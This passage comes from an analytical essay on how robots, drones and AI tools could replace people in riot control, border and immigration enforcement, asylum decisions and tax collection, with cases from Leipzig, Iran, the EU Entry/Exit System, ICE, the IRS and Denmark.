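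The machines themselves are cheap to buy. San Diego's police reported 43 drones worth about $900,000, or $21,000 each. Chula Vista's running costs for one year are about three times what its listed fleet cost, although companies donated some of the aircraft. Among humanoid robots, Rivière and Denain give $13,500 for Unitree's G1 and $130,000 for one made by Figure. At that price, 1,000 G1s would cost $13.5 million. However, a G1 watering plants in a demonstration by the company MindOn spilled water on the floor and poured some onto the leaves, and a robot that clumsy would be of little use in a riot.

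Many governments would also depend on Chinese suppliers for drone parts and robots. According to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, citing an analysis by Andreas Urbanski, formerly of Google Cloud and Airbus, China makes 90 to 98% of the permanent magnets used in drone motors and has tightened export controls on rare earths since 2025. The Chinese companies Unitree and AgiBot each sold more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, while all American manufacturers together sold fewer than 500. A ruler could stockpile machines and parts, since the robots he already had would keep working if he lost a supplier. But a long conflict would wear them out, and he would then depend on Beijing for replacements.

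### Killing and controlling

In July 2016, after negotiations failed, police in Dallas used a remotely controlled robot to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. The robot carried an explosive charge to him on its arm, but it couldn't have disarmed him and brought him out alive.

Armies have automated killing much further than any police force has automated arrest. According to Vision of Humanity, Ukraine produced nearly five million drones in 2025, and some of its models can continue an attack after losing contact with satellites and their operator. Such a drone only has to find and hit its target, while a machine making an arrest would have to take the right person into custody alive and without hurting bystanders.

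Sources disagree about how much this difference protects a population. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that robot soldiers may follow orders that people would balk at, and that finding and destroying dissenters may become relatively cheap. A commenter on the essay objects that the hard part of an occupation is getting people to accept the government. The commenter says insurgents can stop a ruler from using mines and factories, and that the only method that has worked against them is a dense presence of riflemen and police. The commenter adds that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was prepared to kill or displace nearly everyone.

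Another participant replies that a ruler might not need the population's acceptance if robots can guard the mine and work in it. The two mostly disagree about what the ruler wants from the population. A ruler who lives off resource rents or automated industry loses less by killing people than one who needs them to work and pay taxes.

Both sides underrate the threat of force. A crowd that believes armed drones will fire may go home without anyone having to be caught or handcuffed, so a machine that can only kill could still control people, at least briefly. The threat is less useful for making people do something, such as run a power station properly, and it weakens if the ruler proves unwilling to carry it out.

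### Leipzig in October 1989

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. Several thousand police, soldiers and factory militiamen stood ready, though some militiamen had refused to turn up. Many people in the city expected a massacre like the one in Beijing that June. Local leaders asked East Berlin for a decision, didn't get one in time, and ordered the forces to hold back unless the crowd attacked them, and nobody fired. A month later, the officer in charge of the Bornholmer Strasse crossing in Berlin, Harald Jäger, faced a growing crowd and opened the barrier without orders.

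Refusal was only one of the causes. The leadership also hesitated, and the Soviet troops who had crushed the 1953 rising stayed in their barracks. East Berlin never gave the order to attack, and operators in a guarded room could not have given it themselves, but they might have made it easier to give. A leader who suspects that his militia won't shoot at its own workmates has a strong reason not to test it, because an open mutiny would be worse for him than a peaceful march. He would have less reason to fear a mutiny if he could use operators brought in from another region and supervised at their desks.

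Remote control could have made a more direct difference at the Bornholmer Strasse. If headquarters alone had been able to raise the barrier, Jäger could not have decided by himself to open it. The crowd might still have pushed through, or people might have been crushed against the barrier.

### Iran's cameras and gunmen

Iran's government automated surveillance but used people for the violence. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, it installed AI street cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, which requires them to cover their hair and bodies. An uncovered head, like WhatsApp on a phone in Xinjiang, is common and easy to detect. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that women kept defying the rule in public. Better image recognition would have found more of them, but the government would still have had to punish large numbers of women who were no longer afraid.

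In January 2026, millions of people protested across all 31 of Iran's provinces, in the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias. They write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000, though this estimate is uncertain. Surveillance cameras may have helped identify some protesters, but they could not force millions of people off the streets.

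Iran doesn't prove that machines would have failed at this, since nothing in the account suggests that the regime had riot robots to try. The regime survived because enough people were willing to shoot for it, whereas enforcers in Leipzig refused or hesitated. Remote-controlled force would make the most difference to a ruler who can't count on people to obey such orders.

The foreign militias partly filled the role that the reader on Duck of Minerva expected robots to fill, because foreign fighters have fewer relatives in the crowd. But a ruler who borrows them depends on their commanders. Remotely controlled machines could reduce that dependence if the ruler could find operators and keep the batteries charged.

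## Border control: passport gates, asylum claims and immigration arrests

Border guards seldom need force, because most travellers want to get through and so will wait in line, hand over their documents and look into the camera. This cooperation makes passport checks one of the easier parts of state control to automate. Deciding whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth is much harder, as is finding and removing someone who has lived in the country for ten years and wants to stay.

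### One face, one photograph

At an automatic gate, a traveller lays her passport on a reader, which reads her photograph from the chip and checks the issuing state's digital signature. A camera then photographs her, and software compares the two images. If the similarity score is above a threshold and no database lists her as wanted, the gate opens. Otherwise she goes to an officer.

This is one-to-one matching. The software only has to test whether she is the person in the passport, whereas the London police cameras compare each passer-by with a whole watchlist. With 10,000 photographs on the list and a threshold of 0.60, the London software's false alert rate in Mansfield's tests was 0.014%. Spread over the whole list, that means a single comparison with a stranger's photograph goes wrong about once in 70 million times:

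0.00014 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000000014 ≈ 1 in 70 million

A gate also gets a better picture because the traveller stands still and faces the camera, so its operator can lower the threshold and turn away fewer genuine travellers. But the real risk of letting an impostor through is higher than this calculation suggests, because he will not choose a passport at random and may borrow one from a brother who looks like him.

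Officers check the travellers whom passport gates reject. Suppose 10,000 travellers a day use a row of gates that wrongly rejects 2% of them. Officers would need under seven hours to check those 200 people at two minutes each, compared with about 56 hours to check all 10,000 by hand at 20 seconds each. The gates would replace officers for most travellers, but the airport would still need staff for passports with damaged chips, small children and anyone on a wanted list.

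American officials are trying to check travellers without a gate. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Tests Facial Biometrics for Pedestrian Border Exit* describes a trial in spring 2026 at a bridge in Texas, where cameras photographed people walking out of the country, by day and after dark. The equipment had to work despite hats, sunglasses and umbrellas. NEC, which also makes the London software, said it captured high-quality pictures of thousands of pedestrians a day. This is a supplier's claim about picture quality, and it doesn't include an error rate for the matching.

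### Europe's Entry/Exit System

The European Union's Entry/Exit System (EES) records when travellers from outside the EU enter and leave the Schengen area, the 29 European countries that share an external border. According to The Independent's *Warning of four-hour waits at passport control this summer*, travellers give fingerprints and a photograph on their first crossing and need only one of the two on later crossings. The rollout began in October 2025, and since 10 April 2026 the rules have covered every crossing point.

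Waits reached two to three hours at the full launch of the EES. Biometric Update's *EES rollout triggers delays, biometric suspensions at EU airports* reports that Lisbon, Porto and Faro stopped collecting biometrics on the morning of 11 April and resumed that afternoon. In Milan, only 34 of 156 passengers caught a flight to Manchester. One passenger who missed it saw two officers working with one machine while about 16 automatic machines stood unused.

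The time each passenger takes explains much of this. *European border queues lengthen as ees flexibility rules expire* (Corry, 2026) reports that it rose from 20 seconds to 90. If 180 passengers from outside the EU leave a plane and four desks are open, the last passenger gets through after 15 minutes at the old rate and 68 minutes at the new one. The airport would need 18 desks to bring that back down to 15 minutes.

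Face matching causes little of the delay, because a computer can compare two pictures in a moment. The governments had added the task of taking fingerprints and photographs from millions of people who had never used the machines. That burden should shrink as more travellers have a record. Until then, the system needs more staff than stamping passports did, and Europe's airports and airlines say border forces were already short of them. According to Biometric Update's *Major air travel organizations urge EU to allow EES suspensions*, they also blame faults in the automated equipment and the limited use of an app that lets travellers register in advance.

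The European Commission let countries suspend parts of the EES for 90 days after the April launch, with a possible 60-day extension to cover the summer. Airports wanted a full suspension because queues had reached five hours by early July, according to *European airports urge EES suspension as delays hit five hours* (Lilley, 2026). IamExpat's *Summer delays expected at airports as EU rejects calls to pause EES* reports that the EU refused, counting only "20 difficult spots" among 1,500 crossing points. That count can understate the share of travellers affected, because a large airport and a country road each count as one crossing point.

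*No more opt-outs for airport queues* (Corry, 2026) notes that the allowance ended on 6 September, although nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, had asked for an extension. Prague had 150-minute queues on the first day of full enforcement, and Paris had 41-minute waits. Enforcement was patchy elsewhere. Just before the deadline, LBC's *Fears of renewed queues for travellers* reported that the French equipment at Dover, the Channel Tunnel and London St Pancras still didn't work, and that Greek officials appeared to be unofficially exempting British visitors. In December the travel industry was still calling the waits "unacceptable" (Cudahy, 2026, *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says*). Airlines and airports have a reason to complain loudly, because they lose money when passengers miss flights, but governments probably would not have kept switching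 the checks off if they had been working smoothly.

By July the system had recorded 110 million journeys and about 44,500 refusals of entry, or one for every 2,500 journeys. According to IamExpat, the main reason for refusal was the lack of an appropriate justification for the visit, followed by staying longer than the permitted 90 days. A database can count days more reliably than an officer checking passport stamps, but officials still judge whether a young man with little money is really visiting his aunt. These totals do not show how often the system mistook one person's face for another's.

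### What an asylum decision depends on

An asylum seeker has to show a well-founded fear of persecution, for example because of his religion or politics. Suppose a man says that police in his country held him for three weeks after a demonstration and will arrest him again if he returns. Reports on the country may confirm that its police lock up demonstrators, but they can't confirm that he was locked up. The police are unlikely to supply the arrest record, and asking them for it could endanger his family.

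The official therefore has to decide whether to believe him, usually based on a long interview, often through an interpreter. If he gives two different dates for the arrest, he may be lying, he may be confused by what happened to him, or the interpreter may have misheard.

If an official wrongly refuses a man asylum, he may be sent back to be imprisoned or killed. He can appeal, but EIN, a British immigration-law information service, reported in April 2025 that appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average. While he waits, he cannot settle and the government may have to house him. If the official wrongly believes him, someone who doesn't need protection stays, at some public cost, and this may encourage others to try the same story.

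The government seldom finds out about either mistake. People it has deported rarely tell it what happened to them, and people whose false claims it accepted have no reason to confess. Very few cases therefore have a known right answer that could be used to train or test a model. As in Shanghai, a program trained on past decisions would only learn to imitate the officials who made them.

### The Home Office's two tools

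Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, has automated some of the reading in asylum cases with two tools. One uses a language model to summarise interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches the ministry's notes on conditions in each country and summarises what it finds. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared officials who had the tools with colleagues who did not.

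| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged, with and without | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Surveyed users who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

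The 23-minute saving was 32%, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. These numbers are rough because officials logged the cases themselves and the ministry chose which units to include based on availability.

Technical specialists read every summary before an official could use it, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The ministry then found no difference in the quality of decisions. That is reassuring for checked summaries, but the evaluation didn't test how the faulty 9% would affect decisions. It also left out the specialists' time, and if checking a summary takes 23 minutes, the tool saves no time overall.

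The quality test was an internal review of a sample of decisions. Reviewers can spot a badly reasoned refusal but can't verify an applicant's account, such as a claim to have spent three weeks in a cell. The pilot was also too small to check every group of applicants for differences in results.

In the survey, 77% of users thought the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in them. The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from, so officials had to search the transcript for any statement they doubted. Some interviewees said this was why they had saved little time. The designers had left the references out to keep the pilot simple, and could add them later.

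*Saving time, risking lives* (Alsherif, 2026) reports that the ministry was already using the search tool in January 2026 and planned to roll out the summaries that month. It identifies the model behind the summaries as ChatGPT-4, a generation from 2023. The ministry evidently doesn't think it needs a frontier model for this work, though a newer one might leave out fewer important details.

Officially, the tools only assist. In Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), a record of a parliamentary answer, the minister Alex Norris states that officials cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim. A legal opinion reported by EIN is more sceptical, because both tools write new text and so filter what the official considers. An official who doesn't go back to the transcript won't see a remark that the model left out, even if it explains why a claimant gave two different dates.

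*Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper from the British campaign group Open Rights Group, adds that summaries may be less reliable when the applicant's first language isn't English. Applicants would be well placed to notice such mistakes, but *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, from the London university SOAS, notes that they are not told when officials use the tools in their cases, so they have no reason to ask for the summary.

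The labour saving is modest. If the savings from both tools can be added together, they total an hour per claim, or 10,000 hours for 10,000 claims. That equals about six full-time posts at 1,600 hours a year. The ministry still needs officials to hold the interviews, weigh what they hear and write the decisions.

### A machine to catch liars

The EU-funded iBorderCtrl project, which ran from 2016 to 2019, tried to automate lie detection at borders. It developed an animated border guard that questioned travellers through a webcam while software looked for tiny facial movements supposed to indicate lying. In an early laboratory test with about 30 volunteers, some of whom acted out lies, the software classified roughly three-quarters correctly. The project then held trials with volunteers at borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

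Even if the laboratory result held at a real border, the software would be nearly useless there. Suppose that one traveller in 100 lies and that the software is right about 75% of liars and 75% of honest people. Out of 10,000 travellers, it flags 75 of the 100 liars and 2,475 of the 9,900 honest ones:

75 ÷ (75 + 2,475) ≈ 3%

Officers would have to question 2,550 people to catch 75 liars, and would still let 25 through. The real result could well be worse, because an honest refugee may be terrified, while a volunteer told to lie about a bag's contents has little to lose.

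A newer model might not do better. Psychologists have found no facial movement that reliably distinguishes a liar from a nervous person, so the video may contain nothing for any model to learn. Unlike a passport gate, the animated guard had nothing to compare the traveller with.

### Finding people inside the United States

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people from within the United States, and those people try to avoid it. The agency has to find out who may be deported and where they live, then arrest them, hold them and put them on a plane. Software is most useful for the first two steps.

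The data-analysis company Palantir builds much of this software. In 2025 ICE ordered its ImmigrationOS platform for about $30 million to help choose whom to deport and follow each case until the person leaves. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, reports a further order of roughly $45.8 million in June 2026 for case management and analytics. He also describes court records from Maine in which an ICE agent's typed entry about someone who had been observing the agency's operations was enough for officers of another agency to stop that person at the border.

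ICE also runs language models. Biometric Update's *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* describes a platform named STELLA, 12 AI applications in use, and plans for AI agents. The procurement documents describe how the parts connect but include no measurement of how well they choose targets.

People still do much of the work of choosing targets for immigration arrests. Kimery (2026), in *ICE builds nationwide ERO intelligence layer around biometric targeting operations*, reports that ICE wants to hire about 142 contract analysts to support targeting, in a programme worth more than $100 million that links field offices with national centres. The work involves about 1.55 million queries a year. AI output cannot be the only evidence for a target, so on paper, at least, the AI only assists, and a person must find other evidence.

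### Two wrong names for one woman

Officers on the street can use an app called Mobile Fortify. According to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, an officer points a phone at someone's face and the app searches a bank of 200 million images. It returns the person's name, date of birth and nationality, and shows whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation.

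This search is much harder than the one at a passport gate. At the London software's rate of one error in 70 million comparisons, searching 200 million images would produce nearly three wrong matches for every face scanned. ICE's officers take their pictures from close up, and the app may use a stricter threshold, so its error rate could be far lower. But a threshold that works for a list of 10,000 would produce far too many wrong matches here.

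During a 2025 raid in Oregon, ICE's facial recognition app gave two different names for the same woman, and both were wrong. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* relies on testimony from a Customs and Border Protection official. Because the names differed, officers could see that at least one was wrong. The mistake would have been easier to miss if the app had returned the same wrong name twice.

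ICE has told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status and should be trusted over a birth certificate. False matches may be rare, but under that rule a citizen whom the app mistakes for someone else cannot correct the error by showing her papers.

The app can also show that officers were wrong to doubt someone. IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech* describes how agents in Chicago detained a man named Gutiérrez when he had no identification on him, then scanned his face and admitted that he had been telling the truth about his papers. Two anecdotes can't establish an error rate, and neither can the volume of use. That volume may soon grow, because ICE plans to give a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies, according to Cox (2026) in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*.

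### Recruiting officers while buying software

*ICE Plans 5,000 New Hires to Help With Deportation Drive* (Berzon and Aleaziz, 2026) reports that ICE's staff had grown by about 8,000 since President Trump took office, to 29,000 in July 2026, an increase of some 38% in a year and a half. The agency wants to hire another 5,000 people by the end of 2026, most of them deportation officers. *Trump administration to hire 5,000 more Immigration and Enforcement agents* (Figueroa Hernandez, 2026) describes these as part of 10,000 planned hires through 2029.

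Mother Jones' *ICE deployed recruits after a few hours of online training* (2026) puts the budget for recruiting and training at $8 billion, about 175 times the value of Palantir's June 2026 order. ICE has other software contracts, but they would have to be enormous to change the comparison much.

Money attracted plenty of candidates. The agency received more than 220,000 applications in the summer of 2025 and offered incentives of up to $50,000, according to La República's *Atención inmigrantes* (2026). To get recruits to work faster, it cut their training. CBS News' *ICE weakened training requirements for new recruits as it ramped up hiring* summarises a report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department:

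- The academy course for recruits without police experience fell from about 72 days to 42, and 2,253 officers took the short version.
- Another 3,516 recruits, who had police experience, took an online course at their own pace, which some finished in under two hours.
- Together they made up nearly 60% of active deportation officers.

The cuts affected instruction in firearms, the use of force and legal authority. Officers can get a person's name from a phone, but they still need training to know when they may enter a house or fire at a car. Mother Jones reports that federal agents have shot at more than 21 people in the immigration crackdown since Trump's return to office, killing at least six. The inspector general's findings do not show how many of these shootings better training would have prevented. The government announced a return to the longer course in June 2026.

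Arrests rose from 43,900 in June 2026 to 50,925 in August, according to La Nación's *Deportaciones masivas*. The training figures imply about 9,800 active deportation officers, so August's total is roughly five arrests per officer, although other ICE staff also make arrests. The rise may be partly due to better targeting, the new recruits or the pressure on agents to work seven days a week, which Berzon and Aleaziz also report.

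ICE used its software to find more people to arrest and hired more officers to arrest them. It might have needed even more officers without the software, but there is no sign that it intended to manage with fewer. Each extra arrest also needed someone to guard the prisoner, handle the case and arrange the flight.

A government with money and willing applicants could expand its power faster by recruiting people than by automating arrests. ICE ended its staff shortage by hiring thousands of people who had applied unasked, a kind of applicant the Stasi distrusted. In September 2026, nearly 7,500 ICE employees were still waiting for full background checks.

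## Tax collection: reported income, audits and tax calculations

Employers and banks report people's income to tax authorities, which can therefore avoid most of the searching that deportation officers must do to find people in hiding. Tax authorities automated a large part of tax collection with ordinary databases long before language models existed.

### Income that somebody else reports

A nurse with one job and a savings account is easy to tax. Her hospital withholds income tax from her pay each month and sends it to the state, so she can't keep it. The hospital also reports her wages to the tax authority, and her bank reports her interest. An identity number is enough to link both reports to her. Denmark's tax authority then sends her a return pre-filled with these figures, which she only has to correct and complete. A plumber who takes cash is much harder to tax, because nobody else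 reports what he earned.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) measured the difference in a Danish field experiment. Auditors thoroughly checked a randomly selected half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers and deliberately did not audit the rest. The following year, randomly selected people in both groups received letters threatening an audit. Because the audits were random, the results describe taxpayers in general, not just those inspectors already suspected.

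The earlier working paper of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* puts evasion at 0.3% of the income that third parties reported and 37% of the income that people reported themselves. The published version gives somewhat different rates. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the overall rate was:

0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 37% ≈ 2.1%

Nearly nine-tenths of the evasion that auditors found came from the 5% of income that people reported themselves. The true rates are probably higher, because some undeclared work leaves no invoice for auditors to find. Audits and threatening letters made people declare more self-reported income later. They had no effect on income reported by third parties, almost all of which was already declared.

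Reported income is hard to hide because the person who earns it and the party that reports it must collude. To conceal part of its workers' wages, a firm with 500 employees would have to trust all of them to keep quiet, and its payroll records would be evidence against it. Collusion is much easier in a shop whose only employee is the owner's brother.

### Payroll clerks instead of inspectors

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) took in about $5.3 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Enforcement brought in less than 2% of that, according to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026), which summarises a report by the agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Nearly all the money arrived without an audit or a demand, although fear of both is one reason people pay.

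Some enforcement is automatic too. One IRS program compares each return with reports from employers, banks and brokers, and when they differ, the agency can send the taxpayer a notice proposing a correction. This brought in $3.9 billion in 2025. The program probably prevents far more errors than it corrects, because someone who knows that the IRS has her bank's report has little reason to leave out the interest.

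A state that collects taxes through firms needs fewer inspectors, but it depends on the firms instead. Payroll clerks and bank staff aren't state employees, and nobody chose them for their loyalty. If large employers stopped passing on the tax they withhold, the government would notice within weeks. But a large firm has an address, a bank account and directors who can go to prison, so a ruler may find it easier to coerce a few thousand firms than millions of taxpayers or a reluctant corps of inspectors.

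Where most people work for themselves and are paid in cash, there are no payroll records to check against the income they report, and a ruler can't create those records by buying a better AI model.

### Choosing whom to audit

The IRS estimates that taxpayers did not pay $696 billion of their 2022 taxes on time. Underreporting on tax returns accounted for $539 billion of this. The IRS usually needs an audit to find underreported tax, and it can audit very few people. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) reports that the share of individual returns the IRS audited fell from 1% in 2010 to 0.5% in 2016.

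Software helps tax agencies choose which returns to audit. It learns from past returns and their audit results which combinations of entries, such as large deductions on a small income, tended to go with errors. It then scores new returns, and the agency audits some of those with high scores. According to *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (2025), the IRS uses such models for individuals, hedge funds and large partnerships.

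Choosing which returns to audit by score could help inspectors find many more hidden sums. If one return in ten hides a large sum, auditing 1,000 returns at random would find about 100 of them. If four in ten of the 1,000 highest-scoring returns hide one, the same inspectors would find about 400 by auditing those instead.

Measuring the actual gain requires a comparison with random audits, which are expensive because most of them fall on honest people. Random audits also make better training data. A model trained only on returns that inspectors picked will learn the kinds of cheating they already suspected, and it may give an unfamiliar scheme a low score because nobody has ever audited it.

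Audit selection can also be unfair. The IRS's algorithm has historically predicted whether a person misreported, not by how much. Suppose a waitress has a 60% chance of having claimed $500 too much and an investor has a 30% chance of having hidden $50,000. Such a model ranks the waitress first, although the expected misreported amount is $300 for her and $15,000 for him.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* found that more flexible, more capable machine-learning classifiers worsened the distribution of audits by moving them from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. Models that instead predicted the amount of underreported tax moved audits back towards high-income taxpayers and raised more revenue.

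Cost has the same effect. The IRS can use cheap mail audits for most claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers, while a complicated return may need an examiner's visit. When its budget shrank, the agency cut the number of examiners who audit by mail by 15% and lost a larger share of its specialist examiners.

### A return that is three dollars out

Tax collection also requires working out how much each person owes. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this, using 51 invented returns for 2024, all fairly simple and for federal tax only. Each file contained every figure needed, so the model only had to apply the rules and fill in the main form. Four models each attempted every return four times at each of five settings for how much they could reason.

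| Model | Whole return correct | Every line within $5 | Share of lines correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32% | 52% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27% | 43% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 41% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 38% | 77% |

Many of the errors were tiny. In one test, a single parent had a taxable income of $26,000. Claude Opus 4 applied the tax rates:

$16,550 × 10% + $9,450 × 12% = $2,789

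But the official instructions tell anyone with a taxable income below $100,000 to use a printed table. The table gives the same tax, $2,792, for everyone in this category with a taxable income between $26,000 and $26,050.

Bock and colleagues count the return as wrong because the IRS accepts only exact figures. A three-dollar error hardly matters to the Treasury, but two people with the same income must owe the same amount, and an official must be able to explain how the agency calculated it. The models sometimes gave different answers when they recalculated the same return. They also made larger mistakes, such as when Gemini 2.5 Flash used the wrong poverty line to calculate a health insurance credit and the error carried through the rest of the return.

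These models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones would probably do much better. They also had to work out the returns without tax software. Bock and colleagues work for Column Tax, which makes such software, so they have an interest in concluding that it is still necessary. They are probably right, though, because ordinary tax programs already calculate returns like these exactly and give the same answer every time. A model that got 99% of returns right would be less reliable, making mistakes on a million of every 100 million returns.

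Language models may be more useful for writing the programs that calculate taxes. Companies have built only about a dozen of these programs, because programmers have to turn more than 75,000 pages of federal and state tax law into code. If a frontier model could do most of that translation, a government would need the model to write the program and update it when the law changed, but not to process each return.

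### Taxpayers with advisers

A large partnership is much harder to tax than the nurse because no employer reports its income to the IRS. It passes its profits and losses on to its partners, who may be people, companies or other partnerships, and some partnerships have hundreds of thousands of partners in many layers. TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026) reports that the IRS audited 2.7% of partnerships with at least $10 million in assets for 2011 but less than 0.1% for 2023, while the number of these partnerships more than doubled.

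The IRS found nothing to change in 47% of its partnership audits for 2021. This doesn't show how much better its selection was than random selection, because nobody knows how many randomly chosen partnerships would have passed. Audits can recover more than they cost even when many find nothing to change. One study that TIGTA cites found that the IRS recovered $20 for every dollar it spent on auditing complex partnerships.

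The IRS used machine learning, with advice from its tax specialists, to pick 78 of the largest partnerships for audit, and later added four related ones. It ran the model only once. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *The IRS Is Missing the Biggest Offenders* notes that this left out 2,204 returns that met the criteria but arrived after the cut-off date. The agency blamed a lack of staff and time.

A simpler IRS project ran into the same staff shortage. A partnership's assets should equal its liabilities plus its partners' capital, and one year's closing totals should match the next year's opening totals. A spreadsheet can check both. In October 2023 the IRS wrote to 483 partnerships whose figures didn't match. It got no answer from 163 and rejected the answers of another 182. The following April, officials decided not to audit any of these 345 over the mismatches, because they didn't have enough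 people and the three years the law generally allows for an audit were running out.

A language model could have read the replies faster, which might well have left enough time for some audits. It could also help an examiner trace income through layers of partnerships. But the partnership's advisers can use the same model, so the IRS's capability relative to theirs matters. The advisers can test many possible structures against published law before they file, while the IRS has to find out afterwards what they did and show that it was illegal. However, the IRS can demand documents and has the partners' own returns, which the advisers may not have. A frontier model might therefore be worth its price in these disputes, even though it adds little to matching wage reports.

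### The IRS loses a quarter of its staff

The Trump administration began cutting the IRS's workforce in early 2025. TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026) counts 31,273 departures in a year, including about a third of the revenue agents who conduct audits. After some new hiring, the workforce was 28% smaller. According to FedScoop, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in May 2025 that an "AI boom" would make up for at least part of the loss.

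GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Congress's audit office, counts 126 AI projects at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in the first list, from August 2022. One of them looks for possible insider threats among users of IRS systems, so the agency, like the governments of Xinjiang and Shanghai, was using software to watch its own officials. But 77 of the projects were still in development. The staff cuts also removed people who worked on the projects, including 63 from one research unit, and the IRS had no plan for replacing their skills. Particle News' *GAO finds IRS staff cuts jeopardize AI program* reports an official's warning that one audit-selection model might stop working, partly because fewer audits meant less training data.

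Taxgirl gives the results for enforcement:

| Fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and collection staff at year's end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
| Revenue from audits | $7.1 billion | $10.0 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Revenue from collecting known debts | $69.8 billion | $82.1 billion | $81.8 billion |
| All enforcement revenue | $86.1 billion | $98.7 billion | $93.8 billion |
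| Partnership audits started | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |

IRS revenue from audits fell by 35% in 2025, while revenue from known debts hardly changed. Part of the reason is that a computer can send reminders to people who have already declared a debt, without having to judge whether they owe it. The IRS had paused several kinds of automated notice during the pandemic and restarted them in February 2024.

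One unit, the Automated Collection System, brought in more money with fewer people. It collected $14.1 billion and ended the year with 2,857 employees, compared with $12.7 billion and 4,828 employees a year earlier. If staff numbers fell steadily during 2025, the unit averaged about 3,840 employees that year, and collections per employee rose by about 40%. The restarted notices may explain much of that rise. Using the year-end headcounts instead gives a rise of 88%, but this is probably too high because most of the cuts had happened by the end of the year.

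Michigan Public's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) concludes that the IRS staff cuts have backfired if they were meant to improve the government's finances. It is too early to know the full cost because audits can take years to close. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* reports that the agency started 30% fewer audits of individuals in 2025, which will reduce revenue later. However, Treasury officials told Reuters (*Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*) that enforcement revenue rose by 12% in the first five months of fiscal year 2026. Since most of this revenue comes from unpaid balances, it could keep rising for a while even as audits decline.

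GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026) found that IRS service in the 2025 filing season was similar to earlier years, and the IRS processed paper returns in 16 days, down from 20. However, many of the phone staff who had agreed to leave stayed until the end of June 2025, so these results don't show how well the smaller workforce can handle a filing season.

The IRS's staffing decisions for the following year suggest that it didn't expect software to fill the gap. Its chatbots and voice bots had handled 25 million sessions in the 2025 season, according to The Washington Times (2026), but it still took on 2,238 people, some from elsewhere in the agency, to answer taxpayers' questions by phone. In February 2026 it ordered another 1,173 employees to help. More than half of them were in senior grades and kept their pay, so the agency was paying senior salaries for work that junior staff usually do.

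Audits depended on staff and fell when the auditors left, but automated notices kept bringing in money that people had already admitted they owed. These results don't show what AI could do at the IRS, because the government removed the staff before it had systems to replace them.

### Denmark's shared collection system

Denmark, where third-party reporting works well, failed badly when it automated the next step, collecting from people who don't pay. Several authorities collected public debts until 2005, when the state and municipal tax administrations merged. The merged authority planned a single system, *Et Fælles Inddrivelsessystem* (EFI, "one shared collection system"). The ministry later told the Danish parliament that the authority had moved the debts from several older systems into EFI, which started in September 2013.

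EFI was supposed to use a database to calculate what each debtor could afford, impose payment plans and deduct money from wages, without an officer visiting. *SKATs forvaltning af restancer*, by the national auditor, Rigsrevisionen, describes considerable problems from the start. In September 2015, *Rapport om legalitetsanalyse af EFI-delsystemfunktionaliteter*, by the government's lawyers, Kammeradvokaten, reported errors in all three functions, including some that affected the calculation of what debtors could pay. The system had taken money unlawfully, and the government shut it down that month.

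The data and the law both contributed to the trouble. Years later, the minister told Folketinget that the clean-up had proved harder than expected because large parts of the debt records contained errors. Debts also expire after a certain time, but the date can depend on the type of debt and on what the authority has already done to collect it. Programmers had to turn such rules into code and apply them to records that didn't always contain the necessary facts. In Eticas Foundation's *Danish automated tax collection system resulted in the loss of billions*, the legal scholar Hanne Marie Motzfeldt blames mistakes in the data, design, programming and the way authorities integrated the system into their work.

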